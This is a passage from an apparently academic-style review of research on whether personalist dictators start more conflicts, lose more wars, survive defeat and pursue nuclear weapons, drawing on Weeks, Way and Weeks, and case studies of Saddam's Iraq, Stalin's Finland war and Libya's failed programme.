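Controlling for trade and alliances may hide part of the effect. If a ruler frightens away trading partners and allies, and losing them leads to conflict, an estimate that holds trade and alliances constant will leave that conflict out of his effect. Dropping these controls could overstate the effect, because the country may have been poor in trade and isolated before he took power.

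### Strongmen, bosses and the effect of military rule

If unchecked power and military rule each make a regime more aggressive, strongmen, who combine the two, should be the most aggressive. They do have the highest coefficient in the pooled model, but their lead over bosses is only 0.18 (an odds ratio of 1.2) and is not statistically significant. In the within-pair model, bosses have a slightly higher coefficient.

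Military rule and the absence of checks on the leader together raise the odds of starting a dispute by less than their separate effects would imply. Among regimes with checks, replacing civilians with officers multiplies the odds by about 2.65, the pooled gap between a machine and a junta. Among civilian regimes, removing the checks multiplies them by about 3. If these effects were independent, a strongman's odds would be about eight times a machine's (2.65 × 3), but the estimate is only about 3.6 times. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

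Weeks's theory gives a reason to expect the effects of personalism and military rule to partly overlap. Checks restrain a leader only if the people who apply them dislike what he wants to do. Civilian officials often dislike war, so a leader who escapes their control loses a strong restraint. A junta's officers are readier to use force, so a general who escapes their control loses a weaker one. Military rule also makes less difference when the ruler is a personalist, because he can ignore his officers' opinions, and because a civilian boss who rose through purges may trust force as much as any soldier.

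Weeks's results support the view that unchecked civilian rulers start more conflicts than civilian rulers whom a party can remove, but they offer much less support for the same claim about generals. In the pooled model, removing the checks from a military regime multiplies the odds of starting a conflict by about 1.4, compared with 3 for a civilian regime. In the within-pair model, the coefficient is lower for strongmen (0.29) than for juntas (0.45), so on that evidence a country did not become more aggressive when one officer took over from a junta. The figures for military regimes may also reflect hostile neighbours, which could produce both powerful armies and frequent disputes.

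These distinctions tend to disappear when the research reaches policymakers. Andrea Kendall-Taylor told Congress, in testimony published by the think tank CNAS (2019), that personalist dictatorships tend to have the most aggressive foreign policies of any type of regime and are the most likely to start interstate conflicts. She also warned that they had grown from 23 percent of dictatorships in 1988 to 40 percent. Her ranking matches Weeks's pooled estimates, though bosses are only 0.13 above juntas. It doesn't match the within-pair estimates, in which juntas come first. In both models, machines are the least belligerent of the four types.

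### The size of the ruling coalition

A rival theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues, explains the pattern by the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. They call this group the winning coalition and the larger pool it comes from the selectorate. A leader who needs only a few supporters can buy them with money and privileges, and can keep doing so after a lost war. One who needs millions cannot bribe them all, so he has to offer benefits that everyone shares, such as security and victory, and should avoid wars he might lose. Peceny and Butler find the theory useful for understanding their results, and a ruling party usually does have more people to satisfy than a personalist ruler. Weeks thinks her data are evidence against it, because machines start no more disputes than democracies, even though their leaders depend on far fewer people than elected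 presidents do. Machines and juntas also both rest on small groups, yet they differ sharply in how often they start disputes. Coalition size could still explain part of the gap between parties and personalist rulers, but in these other comparisons the preferences of the coalition's members seem to matter more than their number.

### A network model of the same data

The most serious statistical challenge to Weeks's model is that its rows are not independent. Iraq's behaviour toward Kuwait, Iran and Saudi Arabia fills three rows in a given year, but the same government makes all three decisions. Disputes also provoke disputes in return, and countries form clusters with similar friends and enemies. An ordinary logistic regression accounts for these connections only to the extent that its control variables measure them.

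Minhas and colleagues therefore reran the study with a network model. The model lets countries differ in how likely they are to start or attract disputes, allows one state's behaviour toward another to be related to the behaviour it gets back, and estimates hidden similarities in whom countries fight. It recovered the true effects in simulated data better than the standard approach did, and was also better at predicting real cases held back from the analysis.

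Weeks's findings about regime types disappeared in the network model. The appendix to *Taking Dyads Seriously* reports coefficients of −0.003 for machines, 0.03 for juntas, −0.04 for bosses and 0.04 for strongmen, all within one standard error of zero. Coefficients are generally smaller on the network model's scale, but that cannot explain why those for bosses and strongmen fell almost to zero. The coefficient for sharing a border fell only to about a third of its former size, from 2.17 to 0.71, and remained large compared with its margin of error.

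Reiter and Stam's result held up better under the same exercise. Their coefficient for a personalist ruler facing a democracy fell from 1.03 to 0.25 but stayed nearly four standard errors from zero. The evidence that personalist rulers start conflicts with democracies is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start more conflicts in general.

The network model may be too strict. Where one man rules a country for most of the period, as Qaddafi did in Libya for 30 of the 54 years in the data, the model may treat his tendency to start disputes as a lasting trait of the country. This also means that we can't easily use the data to distinguish an aggressive ruler from an aggressive country. Weeks's within-pair model also removes lasting differences, but it still shows a gap between bosses and machines. Since these two demanding methods give different answers, the threefold odds ratio in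 the pooled model looks too high, and the true effect could be anywhere from very small to the within-pair model's odds ratio of 1.6.

### Separating the ruler from the missing checks

A link between personalist rule and conflict, even a secure one, could come from the rulers' character or from their freedom to act on it. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online course on peace research, addresses this by combining the regime types in Weeks's data with an existing estimate of each leader's willingness to use force. In a simple count, bosses and strongmen start disputes most often, with juntas and machines in the middle. The chapter then examines whether a leader's willingness to use force predicts what his country does. If officials in a machine can restrain their leader, a bellicose leader should behave much like a peaceful one.

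In civilian regimes run by a party ("machines") or by one dominant leader ("bosses"), leaders who are more willing to use force are clearly more likely to start disputes. In democracies and both kinds of military regime, the leader's willingness to use force makes little difference. On its face, this means that a ruling party restrains a leader who is willing to use force no better than a boss's hand-picked council does, which would undercut the central mechanism in Weeks's theory.

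The analysis is too rough to support so strong a conclusion. It is a teaching exercise with one observation per country per year, and its only control for a country's circumstances is the time since the last dispute. It doesn't account for the strength or closeness of potential enemies, for example. Leaders of military regimes also tend to score high on willingness, so they may vary too little for an effect to show. Still, a low average for machines doesn't prove that anyone is holding their leaders back, because parties may simply promote cautious men.

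Revolutions offer a better way to separate the effect of a leader's aggression from the effect of the regime, because they tend to bring aggressive leaders to power whatever kind of regime follows. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) found that revolutions ending in personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those ending in other forms of government. If both groups of leaders were equally ambitious and used to violence, the difference must come from what their regimes allowed them to do.

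That condition is hard to verify, because the most ruthless and ambitious revolutionaries are probably the most likely to gain total power. Saddam was vice-president for most of the decade after the Baath Party's coup in 1968. He forced out the president in July 1979, had many senior party members shot within weeks, and invaded Iran in September 1980. His rise removed the people who might have stopped the war and also gave control to a man who wanted it.

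## The case that personalist rulers lose more often and survive defeat

In her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks argues that personalist rulers lose more of the wars they fight and usually stay in power after a defeat. Her theory needs both claims, because it says these rulers gamble when defeat would do them little harm. If they often lost wars and then lost power, their recklessness would need another explanation.

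### How often each type loses

Between 1921 and 2007, strongmen lost 73 percent of their wars and bosses lost 56 percent, compared with 28 percent for democracies and 25 percent for machines. These are Weeks's figures, as given in a 2015 review by Michael McKoy that Almeida reposted on his blog. Juntas lost three of eight wars (37.5 percent), according to Weisiger's review in Reiter and colleagues.

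Weeks counts draws as well as wins and losses, so a regime type that lost a quarter of its wars did not necessarily win the rest. How she codes draws matters most for juntas. Japan fought four of the juntas' eight wars, and she records only the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat. Weisiger thinks a researcher could reasonably count the war in China and the 1939 border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan as defeats too, which would raise the juntas' share of wars lost to five in eight. Combining Japan's four wars into one lost war, as Weeks does for Germany in the same period, would make the share three in five. Either choice would bring the juntas' share close to that of personalist regimes.

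The other percentages also rest on few wars. The Correlates of War Project lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and each type of autocracy fought in only a small share of them. Suppose, for illustration, that bosses lost 9 of 16 wars and machines lost 3 of 12, which gives the reported 56 and 25 percent. If the two types were equally likely to lose, chance would produce a gap at least this large, with bosses doing worse, about one time in ten. Adding strongmen with 8 defeats in 11 wars gives personalist rulers 17 defeats in 27, and chance would produce the resulting gap with machines only about 3 times in 100. The claim about personalist rulers as a group is therefore better supported than any ranking of the four types.

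Smaller disputes provide many more cases. Downes reports that machines do as well as democracies in these too, while bosses and strongmen are significantly more likely to lose. But most militarized disputes end in stalemate, and a state can lose one by backing down. A ruler who faces no audience costs, the political damage at home from retreating from a threat, can bluff often and give way whenever the other side resists. He would then lose many disputes without taking much risk.

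### Worse odds or worse armies

Weeks attributes the defeats to rulers accepting worse odds when losing would do them little harm. In the earlier numerical example, a leader whose colleagues would remove him after a defeat needed a 70 percent chance of victory before he would fight, and a safe ruler needed 40 percent. Suppose both have equally good armies, and their opportunities for war are spread evenly across every chance of victory from 0 to 100 percent. The first leader fights only when his chance is between 70 and 100 percent, so he wins 85 percent of his wars on average. The second fights whenever his chance is at least 40 percent, so he wins 70 percent on average and loses 30 percent, twice the first leader's share.

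The other explanation is that his soldiers fight badly because he has organised the army to prevent a coup. Downes lists the usual methods: replacing able officers with loyal ones, creating several separate forces, forbidding neighbouring units to communicate, and allowing little realistic training. These make it harder for officers to conspire, but also to coordinate an attack. Caitlin Talmadge develops this argument in *The Dictator's Army*, with Iraq's war with Iran as a central case. Saddam relaxed many of these controls after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. He gave commanders more freedom and had his elite Republican Guard train for large attacks. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook the peninsula in less than two days. Iran's exhaustion and Iraq's use of chemical weapons also helped, but Saddam was as free of political checks in 1988 as in 1986, so the lack of checks can't explain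 the improvement.

Wars that other states start can help show whether personalist regimes lose because their armies are weak or because their rulers choose wars badly. A ruler under attack has not chosen his odds, so if personalist regimes also lose these wars unusually often, weak armies are the more likely cause. Poor choices are more likely if they lose mainly the wars they start. Researchers can also compare regimes that had similar numbers of troops, weapons and allies when they went to war. If personalist regimes still lost more often, that would suggest they fight badly, whereas finding no difference would suggest that their rulers had picked stronger enemies. Controlling for military strength may therefore remove part of the effect Weeks is trying to measure.

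Even these tests would not fully separate the explanations, because the same measures can protect a ruler and weaken his army. Three of the eight questions in Weeks's index concern the leader's control over soldiers and the security forces. A high score therefore partly reflects coup prevention, and a link between the score and defeat fits either explanation. Coup prevention also doesn't explain why a ruler with a weak army would choose to fight. If he knew how weak it was, he should be more cautious than other leaders.

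A personalist ruler may not know his real chance of winning a war, because his subordinates have good reasons to hide it. Goemans suggests that when a ruler is surrounded by sycophants, information that contradicts his beliefs may never reach him. An officer who reports that his division can't fight risks his career or his life, while one who exaggerates its readiness may never have to prove it. The ruler can then believe he has a 70 percent chance of winning when the real figure is 40, and start a war he would have avoided with better information. Aides can also soften foreign threats before passing them on, and McKoy notes that Weeks recommends meeting such rulers face to face for this reason. Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from individual cases, since researchers can rarely compare what officials knew with what they told the ruler.

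Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967 shows how a case can match Weeks's predictions for the wrong reason. She classes Gamal Abdel Nasser as a strongman, and he lost badly and stayed in power. But Downes, drawing on work by the political scientist Risa Brooks, says Nasser did not control the army. Its chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, blocked Nasser's attempts to control officer appointments and sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. The intelligence agencies, which Amer controlled, were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel. Nasser gained control of the army only after the war, by purging his rivals. Weeks agrees that Egypt is hard to classify and leaves the decision to country experts.

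### What defeat costs the ruler

By one count, 12.5 percent of personalist leaders who lost wars left office within two years. Downes reports that Weeks found them far more likely to stay in office after a defeat than leaders who face a domestic audience, and that junta leaders lost office about as often as leaders of machines and democracies. Good Authority, a political science site, cites research by Sarah Croco and Weeks in which a personalist dictator who started and lost a war was a quarter as likely to lose office as an elected leader. If that ratio applied to the 12.5 percent figure, about 50 percent of elected leaders who lost wars would have left office within two years, but the ratio covers only leaders who started the war.

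Part of this difference has nothing to do with defeat, because elected leaders also lose office often in peacetime. If they lasted four years on average and faced the same risk every year, 44 percent would leave within any two-year period. For rulers who lasted 15 years on average, the figure would be 13 percent, almost exactly the share who fell after losing wars. A fair test of whether defeat makes leaders more likely to lose office would therefore compare beaten leaders with others of the same regime type who won or stayed at peace. These invented averages suggest that defeat may add little to a personalist ruler's risk, as Weeks claims, but also that the raw gap exaggerates how severely democracies punish defeat.

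*Putin's Forever War* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) uses Croco and Weeks's data to show that since 1945 only 7 percent of personalist rulers have fallen during an interstate conflict that began under them. The essay treats this as a reason for such rulers to keep fighting. But many conflicts last only weeks or months, which leaves little time to remove a leader before the fighting ends.

The strongest objection to the idea that defeat does rulers little harm is Alexandre Debs and Goemans's 2010 finding that rulers who do fall are more likely than democratic leaders to face death, prison or exile. The risk depends heavily on how a leader leaves office. Goemans notes that 121 South American leaders lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 10 percent of those who left by regular means suffered severe punishment, always exile, compared with 76 percent of those who left irregularly, for example in a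 coup.

A leader's expected loss from defeat is roughly the chance of falling from power multiplied by how bad the fall would be. If an elected leader has a 50 percent chance of a peaceful exit, rated as a loss of 10, and a personalist ruler has a 12.5 percent chance of a violent one, rated as a loss of 40, both expect to lose 5. A personalist ruler who considers death or prison more than four times as bad as retirement therefore has more to fear from defeat than the elected leader does, even though he is much less likely to fall.

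Weeks replies that leaders of the most belligerent regimes are very rarely punished. That is a good answer if rulers judge their risk by the record of others like them. But many of these rulers chose to fight their wars and could often choose when to end them. If they avoided the wars most likely to bring them down, this selection effect would make defeat look safer than it is. The record also can't show how afraid a ruler was beforehand.

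A foreign army can remove a ruler even when nobody at home can, so he still has reason to fear an enemy who can reach his capital. After Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978, Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles counterattacked, took Kampala in April 1979 and forced him to flee the country.

### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Weeks uses Saddam's invasion of Kuwait as a leading example of an unchecked ruler's gamble. Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt, partly to Kuwait, and needed high oil prices. Kuwait helped push prices down by pumping more than its agreed quota. Saddam also accused Kuwait of drilling at an angle into a border oilfield to take Iraqi oil. In July 1990 he moved troops to the frontier and demanded compensation.

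Saddam Hussein seems to have expected Arab governments to accept the seizure of Kuwait and the United States to avoid a costly war. On 25 July 1990 he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. She told him that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. This may have encouraged him, although conquering the whole country went far beyond a border dispute.

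Hardly anyone could object. Saddam planned the invasion with a few relatives and trusted commanders and gave the task to the Republican Guard. The regular army's chief of staff learned of it only after it had begun. Senior officials also remembered the party executions of 1979.

The Guard overran Kuwait on 2 August. The United Nations imposed sanctions four days later, and Saddam responded by announcing that he would annex the country. By January 1991 the United States had sent more than half a million troops to the region and gathered a large coalition. The Security Council had set a deadline for Iraq to leave, but Saddam kept his army in Kuwait. After more than five weeks of bombing, a ground offensive drove it out in 100 hours.

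Saddam's refusal to withdraw from Kuwait is better evidence for Weeks's argument than the invasion. A ruling committee might also have misjudged the American response in August 1990. But the danger was plain by January, and colleagues able to overrule or replace Saddam would have had five months to do so. The defeat also fits her account of why personalist rulers lose, since even a well-led Iraqi army could not have beaten the coalition.

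McKoy argues that Saddam may have acted out of fear. He stayed in power by giving money to important groups, and falling oil revenue threatened his ability to keep doing so. The invasion also gave a battle-hardened, mostly Shia and increasingly resentful army something to do outside the country. Retreat might have set off the revolt he feared, and Weeks acknowledges talk of a coup among Sunni generals as the crisis grew. If so, Saddam gambled because people at home could punish him, which is nearly the opposite of Weeks's explanation. McKoy points out that Weeks tests the fear argument against her junta cases but not against Iraq.

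Saddam remained in power for 12 years after the defeat, and Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* cites him and Nasser as rulers who survived catastrophic losses. But this doesn't settle whether he could have expected to survive. In March 1991 Shia rebels in the south and Kurdish rebels in the north seized most of Iraq's provinces, and loyal troops crushed them. McKoy suggests that the uprisings may have saved Saddam by rallying the army and the Sunni population behind him, when they might otherwise have overthrown him. If so, he could not have counted on surviving when he decided to fight.

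Goemans objects more broadly that Weeks's case studies lack a systematic analysis of what another kind of regime would have done in the same position. An earlier clash with Kuwait offers limited evidence. In March 1973, when Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr was president and Saddam his deputy, Iraqi troops seized a Kuwaiti border post and withdrew within weeks under pressure from other Arab states. Iraq wanted Kuwaiti territory before Saddam ruled alone, but it took a smaller risk and retreated. It was also poorer and weaker then, so his rise to sole power is only one possible reason for the difference.

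### Stalin's attack on Finland

Stalin's invasion of Finland in November 1939 is Weeks's other main example of a boss at war. He wanted territory to protect Leningrad and expected a quick victory, so he rejected a slower, more cautious plan from his chief of staff, Boris Shaposhnikov. The purges of 1937 and 1938 had removed thousands of officers, including three of the army's five marshals, and Soviet units were poorly prepared for winter fighting in the forests. Finland held out until March 1940, then ceded about a tenth of its territory. About 25,000 Finns and more than 125,000 Soviet soldiers died. Scholars usually code the war as a Soviet victory, so one of Weeks's clearest cases of recklessness lowers the share of wars that bosses lost. Stalin kept his position and replaced his defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov.

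## The case that personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons more readily

A nuclear programme is a different kind of gamble from a war because it takes years and costs a great deal before it produces anything, and a ruler can usually stop it without a military defeat. If unchecked rulers take this gamble more often too, their record in war is less likely to be the result of something specific to war.

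Way and Weeks were challenging the settled view that regime type has little effect on which states seek nuclear weapons. They quote a 2011 review by the political scientist Scott Sagan that treated this as one of the few points of wide agreement in the field. Christopher Way had co-written two of the studies that found no effect. Democracy could plausibly either discourage or encourage a nuclear programme. Democracies are more open, so officials find it harder to run a programme in secret, and citizens can campaign against it. But elected politicians can also win votes with the bomb, which has been popular in France and India.

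Those studies compared democracies with autocracies as a whole, which dilutes any effect that only some autocracies have. Suppose personalist regimes pursue nuclear weapons in 7 percent of years and all other governments do so in 2 percent. If about half of autocracies are personalist, the average for autocracies is 4.5 percent. The gap between autocracies and democracies is then 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5 between personalist regimes and other governments. A gap of 2.5 points is easy to miss because so few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons.

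### A deterrent that cannot stage a coup

Way and Weeks argue that a personalist ruler has an unusual reason to want nuclear weapons. His abuses at home and attacks on his neighbours give other governments reasons to overthrow him, but the obvious defence, a capable army, is dangerous because its officers could seize power. Nuclear weapons could protect him without strengthening his generals, because the scientists who build them work in secret and don't command troops. A finished arsenal might also deter covert attempts to bring him down, because foreign governments would worry about who would control the warheads afterwards.

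Personalist rulers' character may also make nuclear weapons more attractive to them. Way and Weeks cite psychological studies that describe many of these rulers as intense narcissists who treat the state's achievements as their own. Saddam, Qaddafi and Mao were also former rebels. According to Arms Control Wonk (2015), former rebels are five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who were never rebels.

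A personalist ruler can also pay for a programme more easily, because nobody at home can veto the spending. North Korea kept spending on nuclear weapons while its people starved in the 1990s. A 2011 estimate put its nuclear spending at $700 million a year, or almost 2 percent of its economy. If other countries impose sanctions, the ruler can protect his own consumption and blame foreigners for everyone else's hardship.

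The claim about sanctions is the weakest part of the argument. Way and Weeks acknowledge research by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright that found sanctions more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist rulers depend more on foreign income to buy support. Way and Weeks suggest this could be a selection effect. Party and military regimes may risk sanctions only when they have firm support at home, so those that are sanctioned are the ones best able to survive it. Even so, a personalist ruler who looked at how sanctions had affected similar rulers would have little reason to think them harmless.

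Nuclear weapons also can't deter anyone until they are built, and an unfinished programme can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the American government used the fear of Iraqi weapons to justify the invasion that removed Saddam in 2003. North Korea doesn't fit the point about armies either, since it kept one of the largest in the world while it built the bomb. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, whom Way and Weeks cite, argue that the weapons help the Kim family keep the army's support, which would make them partly a reward for the generals.

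### What the figures show

Historians disagree about when many nuclear programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates. Sonali Singh and Way compiled one, and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke the other. Both lists distinguish pursuit (running a programme to build a weapon) from acquisition (having one). The data run from 1946 to 2009 with one row per country per year, and a country drops out once it has the bomb. Way and Weeks measured personalism with Weeks's eight questions up to 1999 and with an update of Geddes's categories after that.

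The table gives the results in the 2012 draft. The 95 percent ranges are calculated from the draft's standard errors, and the raw odds ratios from its percentages.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist regime-years spent pursuing weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Other regime-years spent pursuing weapons | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Raw odds ratio | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Adjusted odds ratio | 4.95 | 6.11 |
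| 95% range of the adjusted ratio | 1.2 to 20 | 1.1 to 33 |
| Programme starts | 17 | 15 |
| Hazard ratios for starting, four models each | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| P-values for those hazard ratios | .023 to .071 | .040 to .089 |

In their published article, Way and Weeks also found that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, whichever dates one uses. They controlled for population, which the draft did not, so their estimates may differ from the draft's.

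Using Singh and Way's dates, the raw odds ratio is about 3.5 (7/93 divided by 2.1/97.9). The adjusted ratios come from models that also account for a country's number of neighbours, material power, income per person and years since it last had a programme. These models exclude very small economies.

Controls widen the gap between groups here, although they often shrink such gaps. One possible reason is that many personalist rulers govern weak countries that would be unlikely to seek the bomb under any ruler. The wider gap could also be a purely mathematical effect, because an odds ratio tends to grow when a model adds a strong predictor, even one unrelated to regime type. Whether a country had a programme last year very strongly predicts whether it has one this year.

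An adjusted odds ratio of 5 or 6 doesn't mean that personalist regimes pursue nuclear weapons five or six times as often as other regimes. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the countries under each kind of rule had a weapons programme last year. Among countries that had one, a personalist regime has an 83 percent chance of pursuing weapons this year and any other regime has a 50 percent chance. Among countries that had none, the chances are 4.8 and 1 percent. The odds ratio is 5 in each group, but when the two groups are combined, the chances are 44 and 25.5 percent and the odds ratio is only 2.3.

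The estimates also depend heavily on which years the model includes. The economic data end in 2000, and simpler models that run to 2009 give odds ratios of about 11 and 25. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of the difference to the missing years rather than the extra controls. Those years include the end of Libya's programme and North Korea's first nuclear test. Because losing a decade of data cuts the estimate by more than half, the estimate must depend on a handful of countries.

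In the draft, party and military dictatorships don't differ significantly from democracies when they have a category of their own, while personalist regimes differ from both. One would expect this pattern if the studies behind the earlier consensus had grouped personalist regimes with more ordinary dictatorships.

### Controls that hide part of the effect

Earlier studies usually controlled for a country's alliances and its record of conflict. Way and Weeks leave both out of their main models because personalist rule may affect them. If a personalist ruler attacks his neighbours and then wants the bomb as protection against them, comparing him only with leaders who fought as often will understate the effect of personalist rule. Trade and alliances raised the same problem in Weeks's study of disputes.

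They therefore measure danger by counting a country's neighbours, which a ruler can hardly change. This measure is crude because it ignores how hostile the neighbours are. South Korea has only one land neighbour, but it is North Korea. Leaving out hostility can also bias the results, because a threatening neighbour may both help a ruler take total power and make him want the bomb. The estimated effect of personal rule would then include the effect of the neighbour.

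Conflict can thus result from personalist rule in one country and cause it in another, and no single set of controls suits both cases. The result doesn't depend on this choice, however. Way and Weeks replaced the count of neighbours with a country's involvement in militarized disputes, and then with three lists of long-running rivalries. Each time, the coefficient for personalism rose slightly.

The within-country comparison also gives a significant result, but it uses only 771 rows with one set of dates and 657 with the other. Its odds ratios, about 19 and 46, are too large to take literally.

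### Starting a programme

Counting years of pursuit gives the most weight to the slowest programmes. Singh and Way record Libya as pursuing weapons from 1970 to 2003, which adds 34 rows of data for a programme that produced no weapon. France's pursuit, from 1954 to 1959, adds six. If personalist rulers started programmes no more often than other leaders but took three times as long, they would spend about three times as many years in pursuit.

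Way and Weeks addressed this problem with a second set of models that count only the start of a programme. Personalist regimes are still more likely to start one, with a hazard ratio of 2.49 in the simplest model using Singh and Way's dates.

That is a much fairer test of what rulers want, but one list has only 17 starts and the other only 15. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed, and researchers usually require a p-value below .05. Four of the eight models meet that standard, three of them with Singh and Way's dates. The 95 percent range for the ratio of 2.49 is roughly 0.9 to 6.7, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

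Starting a nuclear weapons programme is also rare under every type of regime. If the yearly chance of starting one were 0.5 percent for personalist regimes and 0.2 percent for others, about 10 in 100 personalist regimes would start one within 20 years, compared with about 4 in 100 other regimes.

So few countries have started nuclear weapons programmes that how one or two are classified can decide the result. In a hypothetical dataset where personalist regimes account for 1,600 of 7,900 country-years and 7 of 17 starts, they start programmes 2.8 times as often as other regimes. If regime type made no difference, they would have 7 or more starts about 4 percent of the time. If one of the seven is reclassified as non-personalist, the ratio falls to 2.1 and the probability rises to 11 percent. If two are reclassified, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability is 25 percent.

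Two lists of nuclear weapons programmes disagree about which countries had one and when it began. Singh and Way record Egypt as pursuing weapons from 1965 under Nasser, whose regime Weeks finds hard to classify. Jo and Gartzke record no programme in Egypt or Libya. Iraq's programme begins in 1982 under Saddam on one list, and in 1973 on the other, when Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr was still president.

Both lists give similar hazard ratios despite these differences, which counts in the theory's favour, although the lists share most of their programmes. Way and Weeks also removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, and the effect remained in every case. But they did this only in the models that count years, and they never removed two countries at once.

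### Doubts about all models of this kind

In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) had already described five serious problems with statistical work on nuclear programmes. The first was that the dates of programmes are uncertain and few studies tried alternatives. Way and Weeks address this problem by using two lists of dates. Their study is more vulnerable to another of the criticisms, that such work uses poor proxies for important factors, because the number of borders a country has is a weak measure of how threatened its government feels.

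*More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) describes a 2016 study in which Mark Bell examined 31 variables from across the field that might explain who seeks nuclear weapons. Bell checked whether each variable's effect survived when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models fitted to some cases could predict the rest. He found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and that most models predicted little better than an extremely simple one.

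Bell left open the possibility that some of the variables matter. With so few programmes to study, a real cause could easily fail his tests, so a weak correlation is poor evidence that a factor has no effect. Solingen and Malnight broadly agree, and add that extra rows of data for the same countries don't supply independent evidence. Both points also apply to Way and Weeks's results. Their hazard ratios suggest that personalist rulers are more likely to start programmes, but are far too imprecise to forecast which rulers will.

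### Why many of these programmes fail

Personal rule seems to make leaders more likely to want nuclear weapons but less able to build them. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years, even though much of the science was no longer secret.

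Hymans argues that bad management holds back nuclear weapons programmes in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a "big man" rules and no strong institutions keep him out of technical decisions. The more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes, rewarding flatterers and undermining the scientists. Neopatrimonial rule overlaps with personalist rule but isn't the same. Stalin's Soviet Union was personalist but not neopatrimonial, and its scientists tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the full programme began.

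China under Mao shows how a nuclear programme can survive such a ruler. Its manager, General Nie Rongzhen, put technical skill above political loyalty, and his scientists tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many experts to work on farms and crippled China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began.

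Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans attributes this to distrustful and domineering leaders who wore down scientists who had been enthusiastic after the Israeli attack of 1981. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), based on archives and interviews, describes nearly the opposite problem, a ruler who knew too little to manage the programme.

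In 1985, by her account, the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. This was a mistake because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran that agency. Saddam put Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil ignored Saddam's ban on foreign help, bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and began to make some progress.

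Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iraq could not have made a bomb from its own material before 1994, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Their disagreement matters less for Way and Weeks's theory than for how reassured other governments should be by Iraq's failure.

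Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Qaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s and could not train enough scientists, so he hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian. Some of the Egyptians went on strike when Libya and Egypt fought in 1977. Libyan staff often failed to turn up for work. Sand clogged the research reactor's pipes because nobody could filter the cooling water. Technicians left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady power supply would ruin it. A decade of work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, produced nothing.

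A personalist ruler whom no one can stop from starting a nuclear programme may have destroyed the institutions he needs to finish it. Suppose he is 2.5 times as likely as another leader to start one, but his chance of success is 30 percent and the other leader's is 70 percent. He is then only about 1.07 times as likely to end up with the bomb (2.5 × 0.3 / 0.7). Way and Weeks's finding could therefore be right about attempts and still be almost no help in predicting who will become a nuclear power.

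The Iraqi and Libyan records also raise doubts about the motive. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer's companion article for Good Authority, reports that neither Saddam nor Qaddafi made the bomb his main priority. Their interest rose after foreign attacks and faded when wars or unrest at home demanded attention. Saddam invaded Kuwait at a delicate moment for his programme, which he probably would not have done if he had seen the bomb as his best protection. Hymans infers that Saddam had given up on his scientists. Qaddafi surrendered his programme in late 2003 in exchange for better relations with the United States and Britain.

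Qaddafi's fate may have given other rulers a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him, and North Korea's government publicly blamed his decision to disarm. North Korea had already tested two bombs by then. Its pursuit of the bomb took about 26 years by Singh and Way's dates, which is slow even compared with other recent programmes, but the Kim family stayed committed long enough to succeed.

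### Countries that stop short of the bomb

Nearly 30 countries have at some point had nuclear latency, meaning technology that would let them build nuclear weapons fairly quickly. *When personalism matters* (2024; in print in *Cooperation and Conflict*, 2026) examines whether personalist regimes are more likely to have nuclear latency and whether latency makes them more aggressive. It counts a country as latent if it has no nuclear weapons but runs at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

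For an otherwise average country between 1945 and 2000, the estimated chance of being latent in a given year was 9.9 percent under a personalist ruler and 5.3 percent under another regime. The difference remained in a within-country comparison. This supports Way and Weeks's finding, using more countries than the few that ran weapons programmes. But the estimate again counts years of latency rather than decisions to begin. The plants that make a country latent also have civilian uses, so having one doesn't prove that a government wants the bomb.

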